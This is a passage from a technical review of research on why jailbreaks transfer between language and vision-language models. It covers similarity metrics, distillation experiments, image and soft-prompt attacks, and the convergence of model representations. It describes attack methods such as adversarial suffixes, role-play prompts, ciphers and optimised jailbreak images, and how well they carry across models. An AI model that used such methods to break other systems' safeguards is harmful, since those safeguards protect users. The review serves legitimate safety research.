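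similarity = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

Suppose there are five prompts and k is 2. Prompt A asks for a bread recipe, B for a soup recipe, C for a poem about soup, D for a poem about rain and E for a poem about snow. One model places C near the recipes because of its topic, while the other places it near the poems because of its form.

| Prompt | Nearest two in model 1 | Nearest two in model 2 | Shared links |
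|---|---|---|---|
| A (bread recipe) | B, C | B, C | 2 |
| B (soup recipe) | A, C | A, C | 2 |
| C (poem about soup) | A, B | D, E | 0 |
| D (poem about rain) | C, E | C, E | 2 |
| E (poem about snow) | C, D | C, D | 2 |

Each model has ten links. They share eight of the 12 distinct links, so the similarity is 8/12, or 0.67. Random neighbours would give about 0.33 in such a small set, but only about 0.005 in the actual study, which used 10,000 prompts and k = 100. The measure uses only the identity of the neighbours, so it works for models with different tokenisers and numbers of activations.

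The researchers took each representation from the last token of the prompt, 80% of the way through the model's layers. They chose that depth because it predicted transfer best, which probably makes the correlation look a little stronger than it would if they had fixed the depth beforehand.

All 10,000 prompts were harmless instructions. With harmful ones, two models could look similar because both were about to refuse, and the similarity score would partly reflect the safety behaviour it was supposed to predict. Angell argued in the talk that a correlation found on harmless prompts is therefore the stronger result. An audience member objected that refusal training would leave a model's representations of harmless prompts almost unchanged while completely changing what it refuses. Angell accepted that such counterexamples could exist. Meade and colleagues' student model may be one, since it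 had the same base model as Llama 2's chat version but far less resistance to suffixes, though nobody has reported its similarity score.

### A loose correlation

Transfer scores tended to rise with similarity. No highly similar pair had a low score, but some dissimilar pairs had high ones. Angell called the correlation loose. It was tighter among models with at least 14 billion weights, which the researchers took as a sign that the relationship strengthens with scale. But only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are 70-billion-weight versions of Llama. The six form only 15 pairs, so a few closely related models could account for much of the pattern.

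If some attacks are simply strong, they should transfer well even between dissimilar models. Chang and colleagues measured this in their 150 small models. For each model, they took the 10% of jailbreak prompts that broke it most often and tried them on other models. The prompts worked 99% as often on a model with the same base model, 93% as often on one from a separate pretraining run on the same data, and 92% as often on one trained on different data. Most of a strong prompt's effect therefore carried over even to models trained on different data, although all 150 models had the same architecture and post-training recipe. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) argues that similar behavior is enough for attacks on a model's input to transfer, even if the models represent text differently.

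High similarity is harder to interpret because models from the same family, which make up 57 of the 190 pairs, tended to be more similar. Angell said this was to be expected, since models in a family often have the same training data or are distilled from one another. They also usually have the same tokeniser and similar safety training. Similar representations are therefore only one of several shared features that could explain the correlation. The 133 pairs that cross families are a better test of the researchers' explanation than the full set.

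The closest thing to a replication from 2026 suggests that similarity does add something to family. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, compared 82 models from 24 providers by their answers instead of their activations. They used a separate model to turn each answer into a vector, and defined the distance between two models as

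distance = √(average over prompts of ‖u − v‖²)

where u and v are the two models' average answer vectors for a prompt. To predict how often jailbreaks would succeed on a model, they averaged the success rates of its five nearest neighbours. With most categories of prompt, this was more accurate than using the average for other models from the same provider. Harmless prompts did about as well as a typical harmful category.

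Helm and colleagues also tested whether defences transfer. Each defence was an example of an attack and a refusal, placed before every prompt. They picked the example that worked best on one model and used it on another. Examples from the nearest model lowered the attack success rate by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 for those from another model of the same provider. Those figures come from a judge that looks for refusal phrases. With a language model as the judge, the reductions were closer, at 22.1 and 21.2 points. Helm and colleagues mostly predicted how often a model fails rather than which attacks two models share, so their results support the first study only indirectly.

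The researchers also gave a single Gemma model 100 different system prompts (the standing instructions that a provider puts before a conversation). The attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80%, even though the weights were identical. Two commercial chatbots built on the same model could therefore differ considerably in vulnerability, and outsiders comparing them usually can't see the system prompts.

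Capability is another possible confounder. The judge gives a high score only for useful harmful help, so an attack that uses a cipher fails on any model that can't decode it. In the talk, Angell described a model that misread a request with its vowels removed and gave harmless advice about logging in to another computer. Models of similar capability will tend to succeed or fail at the same ciphers, and capable models may also represent text more alike. The tighter correlation among the larger models suggests that capability isn't the whole explanation, but this evidence is weak because there are so few models.

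Differences in capability could also explain another published finding. Angell and colleagues report that role-play jailbreaks transfer far more often than ciphers. Their explanation is that attacks in natural language exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of one model. *SoK* (2026), a survey that includes its own tests across models, agrees on the pattern, at least for attacks that reword a request persuasively, and suggests that such attacks encode strategies that don't depend on the model. But every assistant can read a role-play prompt, while only some can read a given cipher, so the same pattern would appear even if shared representations played no part.

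### Distillation on harmless answers

Correlations can't show which of these explanations is right, so Angell and colleagues used distillation to change the similarity of three pairs of models, each pair from two different families. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on answers from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, and Qwen 2.5 14B on answers from Gemma 2 27B. The teacher answered 52,000 harmless instructions and never received a harmful request. The researchers also added 5,120 refusals that the student had written before distillation, because fine-tuning on ordinary answers tends to destroy a model's safety training.

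Similarity rose sharply early in training and then levelled off. Between Gemma and Qwen it rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the models shared an average of about 59 out of 100 neighbours, up from about 44. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. These are large changes, since few pairs in the first part of the study exceeded 0.5. However, part of the rise may be specific to the prompts, because the 10,000 prompts used to measure similarity come from the same dataset as the 52,000 training instructions.

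Distillation within a family, such as from an 8-billion-weight Llama model into a 3-billion-weight one, barely changed the similarity. The researchers suggest that the smaller model already represents text as much like the larger one as it can. They add that small models are often distilled from larger relatives, or trained on the same data, before release. A developer could therefore train one family member on another's answers without changing this measure much.

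To measure how distillation affected transfer, Angell and colleagues selected the inputs whose strength on the student exceeded a threshold and averaged their success on the teacher. This average rose during distillation for all three pairs at every threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. In the talk, Angell described the increase as somewhat marginal for the smaller models and larger for the biggest pair. The researchers also optimised new suffixes against each student before and after distillation, and those from the distilled students transferred better in every case. The improvement was again marginal for the smallest pair, but was almost 50% or more for larger models.

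### What distillation changed

The first version of the paper states that greater similarity "causally improves" transfer. The abstract of the published version says only that distillation "systematically increases" it, which is closer to what the experiment can support. The researchers altered the student's training data, which changed more than similarity. The student may also have picked up the teacher's style, its usual way of beginning an answer, or its sense of which requests are acceptable. Similarity and transfer also didn't rise in step. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at one layer, while transfer depends on the whole model. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if something other than similarity caused part of the gain.

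According to the talk, a well-known role-play jailbreak had a strength of almost 0.9 on the student, Qwen 2.5 7B, before distillation but seldom worked on the teacher, Llama 3.1 8B. After training on Llama's harmless answers, Qwen resisted it much better. This apparent safety gain also affects the transfer measure, which includes only inputs that are strong against the student. Suppose 1,000 inputs are strong at first. Of these, 300 use a template that never works on the teacher, and the other 700 succeed on the teacher 30% of the time, so the transfer rate is 21%. If the student learns to resist the template, those 300 inputs drop out and the rate rises to 30%, although the teacher and the other 700 inputs have not changed.

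In that example, the student became more like its teacher by losing a weakness rather than acquiring one. The first version of the paper says that students inherit their teachers' vulnerabilities, but the average alone can't show this. Losing the role-play jailbreak can't explain all the gains, though. According to Angell, it also worked on the Gemma 2 models, so dropping it from a student's list would not raise transfer to Gemma 2 27B, the teacher in the pair with the largest gain.

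It is also unclear how much the identity of the teacher matters. When an audience member asked whether Qwen's new resistance came from Llama or was a side effect of any further fine-tuning, Angell replied that there wasn't enough evidence to tell. The same doubt applies to transfer. Extra training that includes thousands of refusals could make a student harder to break, and the attacks that still break it would then be more likely to work on any target, as may have happened in the *LoFT* experiment. A natural control would train the same student on a different model's answers, with the same refusals, and test whether transfer to the original teacher still rises.

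Despite these doubts, the experiment shows that training on a competitor's harmless answers can be enough to raise transfer from the student to the teacher. High transfer is not necessarily a sign of distillation, however, because the first part of the study found that jailbreaks also transfer well between some dissimilar models without any added training. Similarity has the same limitation. Distillation raised the similarity between Gemma and Qwen from 0.28 to 0.42, but 0.42 is within the range already found among the 20 models, so an investigator who didn't know the starting value would have no reason to single out the pair.

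The experiment also tested transfer only from students to their own teachers. It did not test transfer between two commercial models that had both learned from a third, or between two models whose developers had collected some of the same chatbot answers from the web. The students received 52,000 answers from a single teacher in one concentrated round of training. A small share of such answers scattered through a huge pretraining set might have a much weaker effect.

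### Representations or safety training

Angell and colleagues have good reasons to think that shared representations matter, since similarity on harmless prompts predicted transfer and training on harmless answers increased it. But neither finding rules out a role for safety training, because post-training shapes how an assistant answers harmless questions as well as harmful ones. A teacher's harmless answers could therefore pass on some of its safety training, which would fit Qwen becoming more resistant after learning from Llama.

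Ball and colleagues' work on suffixes also suggests a narrower mechanism, involving the refusal behaviour that safety training instils. They found that a suffix's push away from the refusal direction predicted its success. This is compatible with an explanation based on similar representations if safety training builds on distinctions that models already make. Two models with similar representations might then connect refusal to similar features of a request and fail on similar inputs. Safety training would still be part of the explanation, though, and models with similar representations but different safety training should share fewer jailbreaks.

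Chang and colleagues controlled both the base models and the safety data, so their study provides some evidence on the role of safety data. They repeated the post-training of three base models with safety examples from other public datasets. Two models built on the same base model still agreed more than two from separate pretraining runs, by 0.178 with the new safety data and 0.175 with the old. So something a model acquires in pretraining affects which jailbreaks work on it, whichever of the two sets of safety data it receives. This favours Angell and colleagues' view, although the separate runs used the same pretraining data, so the effect here comes from the particular run.

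However, the three base models all came from one data recipe, and each figure compares models with the same safety data. The figures therefore don't show how much different safety data would change which jailbreaks work.

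## Attacks on internal representations that fail to transfer

Text jailbreaks often work on several chatbots, but two 2024 studies found that image jailbreaks hardly ever did. Both studies attacked vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. In the most common design, a vision encoder (a network already trained on images) turns an image into vectors. A small network called a projector converts these into the kind of vector that the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them along with the user's text. If text jailbreaks transfer because chatbots share a weakness, it is odd that images exploiting the same language models rarely do.

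### Image jailbreaks on vision-language models

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 40 open models. The researchers optimised images against 30 of them, one at a time, and every image jailbroke its source model within about 500 optimisation steps. The images also worked with harmful requests that had not been used in the optimisation. But they had little or no effect on any other model, even one that had the same language model or vision encoder as the source. The researchers then optimised single images against eight models at once, because this had helped attacks on image classifiers to transfer. Those images jailbroke all eight models but did not jailbreak any others.

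Images made for one model transferred only to near-copies of it, and only partially. Four of the models had started from identical weights, including the projector, and trained on overlapping data. An image made for one of them raised the score for harmful and useful replies on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was made for. Further training weakened the transfer. An image made for a model after one pass through its training data scored only about 40% on the same model after three passes, where the score without an attack was already about 30%. Images made to attack eight near-copies together transferred strongly to a ninth, with one exception. That model had the same starting weights as the others, but its developers had trained the projector alone before training the rest. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the way a picture's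 vectors enter the language model matters a great deal.

*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) found the same failure in Chameleon, which has no projector. Chameleon converts both images and text into tokens and was trained on both from the start. Images optimised on its 7-billion-weight version succeeded on up to 72.5% of new harmful requests to that version, but never on the 30-billion-weight version. On LLaVA-1.6, a model from another family, the images raised the success rate only from 8.8% to 10%, while a text suffix from the same source model raised it to 41.3%.

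The evidence for this contrast between text and images has weaknesses on both sides. The 41.3% came from the best of three suffixes, and another of the three scored 7.5%, which is below the rate without any attack. None of them exceeded 6.3% on the larger Chameleon, which refuses almost everything. The search for the images replaced the step that turns pictures into tokens with an approximation. When Rando and colleagues restored the normal step in a separate test, the kind of image behind the 72.5% figure had no effect even on the smaller Chameleon, so its failure on other models is unsurprising. A second kind still worked 47.5% of the time on its source model with the normal step in place, and it didn't transfer either, so it is better evidence that image attacks fail to transfer.

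### Two networks that compute the same function

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), Gupta and colleagues proposed that whether an attack transfers depends on where the attacker makes the change. They developed this explanation in a later version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*. They argue that attacks on the input can transfer freely because they alter something any model can receive, such as the words of a prompt. An attack on the representation instead alters the activations inside one model, and they argue that it transfers only if the two models' internal coordinates line up.

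Their proof uses a very simple network:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the network's representation of the input x, a list of H numbers, and w is the readout, a list of H weights that turns the representation into a single output. The output could be a score for how ready the model is to comply. Now take any invertible matrix Q and build a second network with

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw

The two changes cancel, so the second network gives the same output for every input:

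f̃(x) = w̃ · φ̃(x) = w · QQ⁻¹φ(x) = f(x)

If an attacker replaces the input x with x′, both models' outputs move from f(x) to f(x′), so the attack transfers perfectly for any Q. If the attacker instead adds the same vector δ to both models' representations, the first model's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w̃ · δ, which equals w · Qδ. The attack has the same effect on both models only if w · Qδ = w · δ.

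Suppose one network has the representation (1, 3) and the readout (2, 0), so its output, the dot product of the two, is 2. Rotating both vectors by 90 degrees gives a second network with the representation (−3, 1), the readout (0, 2) and the same output. Adding (1, 0) to the first network's representation raises its output to 4. Adding the same vector to the second network's representation doesn't change its output, because its readout has no component in that direction.

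With more dimensions, a lucky match becomes very unlikely. Gupta and colleagues let Q be a random rotation and consider the strongest attack of a given size, which points along w. The share of its effect that carries over is

R = (w · Qw) / ‖w‖²

A random rotation sends w in a random direction, so R behaves like one coordinate of a random point on a sphere in H dimensions. Its average is zero and its variance is 1/H. Its typical size, ignoring the sign, is about √(2/(πH)). Many language models with seven or eight billion weights have H = 4096, which gives

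√(2 / (3.1416 × 4096)) ≈ 0.012

On average, about 1.2% of the effect transfers, and half the time it pushes the second model away from compliance. Gupta and colleagues' bound puts the chance that at least a tenth of the effect transfers at less than three in a billion.

One can build such a pair from a real language model, nearly all of which are currently transformers. *SliceGPT* (2024), a paper on making models smaller, shows that one can rotate a transformer's internal vectors by any orthogonal matrix and adjust the weights to keep the output the same. Someone who copied a model could therefore make a version that produces the same text but is almost immune to internal attacks made for the original.

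Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that separately trained models differ by more than a rotation. Such models also don't compute exactly the same function. The proof shows that identical behaviour is not enough for an internal attack to transfer, but it doesn't show that input attacks will transfer between real models. That depends on how similarly the models behave on strange inputs. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, reports evidence from image classifiers that the boundaries where two models change their answers were closer to each other, on average, than to the inputs. A change large enough to push a picture across one boundary would then often push it across the other.

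An attacker can also use a model's internals to design a change to its input. *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Inkawhich, 2019) did this with pictures, choosing each change for its effect on a network's internal features. This attack beat competition-winning attacks by over 30% on measures of targeted transfer, in which the target model has to give a particular wrong answer.

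### Tests on real models

For their first experiment, Gupta and colleagues used ten ResNet18 image classifiers trained on the same data with the same recipe, differing only in their seed. When they optimised a single pattern of pixel changes and applied it to many pictures, it fooled the other networks about as often as the network it was optimised on, or slightly less. Changes to the activations at an inner layer fooled the network they were optimised on just as well but were ineffective on the others. The failure of an internal attack to transfer is therefore no evidence that two models learned from different data.

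The counterpart for language models is a soft prompt, a series of vectors fed to the model ahead of the word vectors of the user's request. These vectors need not match any real words. Gupta and colleagues optimised soft prompts of 80 vectors to make models comply with harmful requests. A soft prompt fits only models of the same width, so they sorted eight models into three groups by width, with no two models in a group from the same developer. The soft prompts rarely worked on the other models in the group. They also often failed on their source model, depending on the random start of the search, which the researchers list as a limitation.

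Soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on each of three datasets, saving it every 200 steps up to 800, for a total of 13 versions including the original. Many attacks worked as well on another version as on the one they were developed on. The average cosine similarity between two versions' representations of the same text was above 0.9, so their vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. For independently developed models, it was below 0.05.

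*Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) reports that harmless soft prompts for recalling facts "generalize extremely poorly" from one model to another. They transferred decently only between distilled models and their teachers, probably because the students' word vectors had started as copies of the teachers'. If so, training on the teacher's outputs alone might not have been enough to make the prompts transfer.

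Gupta and colleagues also tested text attacks on 16 vision-language models. They optimised each suffix on two models from the same family, then tried it on the other 14. Every suffix worked on some of the 14, but success ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the target, and there were signs that suffixes transferred better between models built on the same language model. Text attacks can therefore transfer between vision-language models, although image attacks had not. But the researchers supplied no pictures in this test, so they were in effect attacking the underlying language models. The targets were probably also easy to attack, because adding vision to a language model can undo part of its safety training, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out. By contrast, the well-defended chatbots that Meade and colleagues tested resisted nearly all transferred suffixes.

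Finally, Gupta and colleagues looked for the point in the models at which image attacks stop transferring. Just after the projector, no two models represented the same pictures similarly, but by the last layer, models built on the same language model had very similar representations. When they optimised the vectors at the projector's output instead of the pixels, the attacks transferred. This supports the claim that aligned coordinates are enough for an internal attack to work on another model. However, the researchers inserted the vectors directly into the target model, so no picture transferred.

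### Are images a special case?

Gupta and colleagues' distinction doesn't easily explain why these image attacks fail to transfer, because a picture is an input. Their proof implies that if two models computed the same function of pictures and text, a picture that worked against one would work against the other. When a picture doesn't transfer, the two models must respond to it differently. Gupta and colleagues attribute this difference to the projectors. Each model has its own projector, so the same change to the pixels produces unrelated changes in the vectors that reach the two language models, and the picture behaves like an internal attack. This explanation fits the model whose developers trained its projector separately, which resisted even images made for its near-copies. It doesn't explain the failure on Chameleon, which has no projector. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the two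 Chameleon models also represent images differently, but they did not test models of this design.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that transfer may also fail because the search has too much freedom. A suffix of 20 tokens can take roughly 10^100 values, while an image of the size they used can take about 10^2,000,000. Among so many images, the search can easily find one that exploits a quirk of a single model, or of eight models at once. This would explain why breaking eight models took no more steps than breaking one. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports this view. It attributes the earlier failures to overfitting to the source model and reports image jailbreaks that transfer strongly to other models. So different projectors don't seem to stop every image, although they may still make transfer harder. The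 2024 failures thus partly reflect the attacks that researchers tried, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that transferable image jailbreaks don't exist.

### Internal attacks as evidence of ancestry

A text attack needs only similar behaviour to transfer, and most chatbots behave similarly. For an internal attack to work on another model without adjustment, the two models must also use nearly the same coordinates, which separately trained models rarely do. When an internal attack transfers this way, it is therefore much better evidence that the models are related than when a text attack transfers.

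It is hard to say how much better, because researchers have tested few unrelated models in this way. The three groups in the soft-prompt experiment contain only seven pairs. Even if none of those pairs had shown any transfer, the true rate among unrelated pairs could be as high as 35%, using the usual 95% limit. The likelihood ratio could then be as low as 3, even if transfer between versions of one base model were certain. A ratio of 3 would raise a prior probability of 0.3 to 0.55, whereas the single shared jailbreak in Chang and colleagues' 150 models would raise it to 0.35. The ratio would be far higher if real models differed as randomly as the proof assumes, but only tests on many more unrelated pairs can establish that.

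Such a match points to copied weights. It would not show that a company had trained its model on a competitor's answers, because that training does not force the student model to adopt the teacher's coordinates. Outsiders also can't run this test on most commercial chatbots, because it requires access to both models' activations.

A failed transfer is much weaker evidence against shared training than a successful one is for it. A copy of a model with rotated internal representations would fail the test, and ordinary further training can be enough to stop an attack from transferring. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) reports that standard image jailbreaks rarely transferred between fine-tuned versions of the same vision-language model. A purpose-built attack succeeded on more than 86.5% of attempts against such versions, so they had kept weaknesses from the base model that the standard jailbreaks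 did not exploit.

Transfer can also be partial. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) moved soft prompts for detecting objects in pictures between versions of a vision-language model. They beat the target's score without a trained prompt on 13 of 20 datasets and fell below it on the other seven, for an average gain of 0.8 points. They also did better on 18 of the 20 than a description in words of the same prompt, so text is not always the form that carries over best between related models. Anyone who used soft prompts to test for ancestry would have to decide how large a gain counts as a match, and would need results from unrelated models to do so. (Some researchers train a separate network to translate soft prompts between models, as in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (2021). Success with such help is less surprising.)

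Outsiders can send images to a commercial model. *Tracking the Copyright of Large Vision-Language Models through Parameter Learning Adversarial Images* (2025) proposes images that make a model and its fine-tuned descendants give a chosen answer, while unrelated models give a different one. Ordinary image attacks transfer poorly, which helps keep false matches rare. But Cui and colleagues' results mean that the developer of such a test can't rely on this and has to check each image against unrelated models.

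### Shared patterns and shared coordinates

Angell and colleagues describe jailbreak transfer as "a consequence of representation alignment", while Gupta and colleagues' proof seems to make representations irrelevant to text attacks. Much of this conflict arises because the two groups mean different things by alignment. Angell and colleagues compared which prompts lie near one another in each model, and rotating a model's representations doesn't change that. A rotated copy of a model would therefore get a perfect similarity score of 1 from them, although its vectors would have an average cosine near zero with the original's. Text jailbreaks would transfer perfectly to the copy, but internal attacks would hardly transfer at all, as both accounts predict.

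Real models may well be related in this way, with similar patterns in different coordinates. Gupta and colleagues also computed centred kernel alignment, a score that ignores rotation, as the nearest-neighbour measure does. Pairs of independently developed models scored from about 0.4 to 0.99, even though their cosines were close to zero. But the high scores are weak evidence of a shared pattern, because they come from only 100 pieces of text, and two sets of 100 random vectors with 4,096 numbers each would score about 0.98 by the same formula. The nearest-neighbour measure is more reliable here, because random neighbours score close to zero with as many prompts as Angell and colleagues used.

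It is still disputed whether text jailbreaks need a shared pattern to transfer. Q can stretch some directions a thousandfold instead of only rotating them. This changes which prompts are neighbours, but the readout compensates and the output stays the same. Text attacks would transfer perfectly between two models related by such a Q, despite their low similarity score. A shared pattern is therefore not necessary in principle, and Angell and colleagues' data include dissimilar pairs with high transfer. The correlation they report between similarity and transfer also doesn't show that the pattern causes transfer, because models that arrange prompts alike will usually answer alike too. Separating the two explanations would require pairs of models that answer equally alike but differ in how they arrange prompts.

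Representations still matter in practice, because real models only approximately agree, and how a model arranges its features can affect which strange inputs it gets wrong. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) examined this in small artificial networks whose activations represent more features than they have dimensions, so that the features overlap and interfere. The transfer rate of input attacks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' feature arrangements became more alike. Correlations in the input data constrain the arrangement in these networks. If language models work similarly, this is one way similar training text could produce shared weaknesses.

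## Whether separately trained models form the same representations

Two models might arrange prompts alike because they trained on similar text, or because there may be only one good arrangement to learn. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", whatever their architecture, training objective or kind of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that real things cast on a wall. On this view, text and pictures are shadows of the same world, and models trained on either learn some of that world's structure.

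How to interpret transfer depends on the cause of any convergence between models. If models become alike because the world or the task has one structure, attacks should often transfer between two companies' models even if the companies share no data and never used each other's outputs. If the cause is instead that the models were trained on the same web pages, transfer is evidence of common data, but not of training on a competitor's answers. Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks transfer better between models with similar representations, which fits both explanations.

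### What the hypothesis rests on

The argument starts from three measurable claims: separately trained networks represent inputs in similar ways, the similarity grows as models become more capable, and it extends across media, such as text and pictures. The further claim that the models are converging on the structure of reality is an interpretation of these measurements.

Huh and colleagues compared pairs of models using nearest-neighbour overlap. This works like the similarity measure in Angell and colleagues' jailbreak study, except that it divides the number of shared neighbours by k.

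"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compares 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training images. For each of 1,000 photographs of places, it measures how many of the photograph's 10 nearest neighbors two models have in common. It also groups the models by how many of 19 classification tasks each could solve. The models that solved the most tasks were more similar to one another than the weak models were.

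Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. They gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, then checked whether each picture's neighbours matched its caption's neighbours. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. The highest score was only 0.16, meaning that fewer than two neighbours in ten matched, though chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues did not settle whether 0.16 reflects strong similarity obscured by noise or poor similarity with major differences still to explain.

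Training data affected how closely the models' representations matched. Vision models trained on captions matched the language models better than other vision models did, but the match weakened after further training on image classification.

### Three proposed causes

Huh and colleagues propose three reasons for convergence. First, models now learn many tasks at once, and fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Second, larger models have more capacity, so if a best representation exists, they are more likely to be able to express it. Two large models should therefore both end up near it, while two small ones may end up with different compromises. Third, neural networks are biased towards simple ways of fitting their data, and there are fewer of these than of the complicated ways open to a large model.

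They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised case. Suppose a model learns to tell pairs of things that occur close together from pairs picked at random. With enough data and capacity, the dot product of two things' representations becomes

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If two words each appear in 1% of passages and both appear in 0.2%, they occur together 20 times as often as chance would predict, and the logarithm is about 3. If every event in the world has exactly one picture and exactly one description, pictures and text have the same co-occurrence rates, and models of either kind arrive at the same dot products.

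As a partial check, the researchers estimated which colours occur near each other in small photographs, and separately extracted language models' representations of 20 colour words. Both produced a layout of colours roughly like that of human perception.

None of this shows whether models converge on the structure of the world or on the contents of the web. The formula contains only co-occurrence rates, which a model learns from its training data. Two models trained on the same archive will learn the same rates even where the archive is wrong, as with the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". The three causes have the same limitation, because more tasks, more capacity and simpler fits could all bring two models closer to the best account of a shared dataset.

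### Correcting for chance

Researchers spent much of 2026 disputing how much of the measured convergence is real. The dispute began when Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that common similarity scores can rise with a model's size even when there is no similarity. To remove this effect, they compared each score with the scores the same models get on shuffled data.

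In the earlier nearest-neighbour example of five prompts (two recipes and three poems), the two models share eight of their ten links when k = 2, an overlap of 0.8. Shuffling the prompts for the second model only might pair its vector for the bread recipe with the first model's vector for the poem about snow. Any overlap that remains is due to chance. Five prompts have 120 possible orders, including the original, which is few enough to check them all.

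| Shared links (out of 10) | Number of orders |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4 |
| 8 | 12 |
| 6 | 16 |
| 5 | 16 |
| 4 | 72 |

The average is five shared links, which matches the formula for chance overlap, k / (n − 1), with n = 5 prompts. Sixteen of the 120 orders, or 13%, give at least as much overlap as the true pairing, so an overlap of 0.8 is not significant at the usual 5% level.

Gröger and colleagues turn this comparison into a corrected score. They set a threshold τ that about 95% of the scores don't exceed, and compute

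corrected score = (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

with any negative result set to zero. Here τ is also 0.8, so the corrected score is 0. With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, chance overlap is only about 0.01 and varies little between shuffles, so a score of 0.16 hardly changes.

The correction matters more for scores that compare all the inputs at once, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, CKA uses a table of the similarities between every pair of inputs, after subtracting averages. If K and L are the two models' tables, each treated as one long list of numbers, then

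CKA = (K · L) / (‖K‖ × ‖L‖)

This score is high by chance when the vectors are long compared with the number of inputs, so wider models look more alike. Deeper models do too, because researchers often report the highest score from comparing every layer of one model with every layer of the other, and more comparisons produce a higher maximum by chance. Gröger and colleagues account for this by applying each shuffle to all layers and taking the maximum again.

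They then repeated the comparison of vision and language models on 204 pairs. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or on the overall arrangement, and called this the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's student. However, a correlation of 0.45 is still well above zero, so some of the wider convergence remained.

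### How large a neighbourhood?

Even the agreement on neighbours may be less detailed than it appears. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1%, and some count as neighbours only because the set contains nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the set to 15 million, and the overlap between a vision model's nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the set, so that it always covered the nearest 1%, the overlap held steady. Vision and language models agree on broad categories, but not on which of a thousand pictures of cars is most like a given one.

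Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models had much higher overlaps, between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. In a separate test with detailed captions, six language models from several families ordered items within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Comparisons between language models are more relevant to chatbots, and these results mean that a high similarity score between two companies' models is unremarkable.

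The tendency for more capable language models to match vision models more closely has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones, and found that higher scores on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks no longer went with a closer match. The trend partly continued on benchmarks closer to plain text prediction.

### Neighbours, distances and layers

Gröger and colleagues compared nearest-neighbour overlap, which is local and ignores exact distances, with CKA, which is global and depends on them. To separate these two differences, You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, added a global measure that ignores exact distances. They linked all the inputs in each model into a minimum spanning tree, the network that connects them with the least total length, and counted the links that two models' trees shared.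 On the same 204 pairs, this overlap also rose with capability after correction.

They then required the models to agree on distances too. A shared link counted in full only if it had the same relative length in both models, and otherwise received the weight

weight = exp(−|log(length in model 1 / length in model 2)| / t)

where a smaller t is stricter. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the weight is 0.91 for t = 1, 0.39 for t = 0.1 and almost zero for t = 0.01. At these settings, the neighbour score kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value, and the tree score behaved almost identically. A stricter test always lowers the score, so the drop itself is not surprising. The better evidence is that the trend with capability also flattened. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart they are.

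*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replies to all of these studies. It points out that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the paper's own measurements, these links made up about 88% of the links that two models' trees shared, so the supposedly global measure mostly repeats the local one.

Their main objection to Gröger and colleagues concerns the maximum over layers. They derive the CKA that shuffled data produce on average:

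chance CKA = √(p × q) / (n − 1)

Here p and q are the effective numbers of dimensions that the two models use at the layers compared. With 1,024 inputs and 100 effective dimensions in each model, chance CKA is about 0.1. If one model uses 400, chance CKA is about 0.2. When researchers take the maximum over layers, the layer with the highest chance level tends to set the threshold, even if the best real match is at another layer. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 against a threshold of 0.40, and a large one scores 0.60 against a threshold of 0.55. Their corrected scores are 0.17 and 0.11, so the large model looks less similar despite its higher original score.

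Shi and colleagues tested this in four families of language models. For each family, they measured how consistently CKA with vision models changed with language model size, on a scale from −1 (always falls as size increases) to 1 (always rises).

| Family | Trend before correction | Trend after correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
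| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

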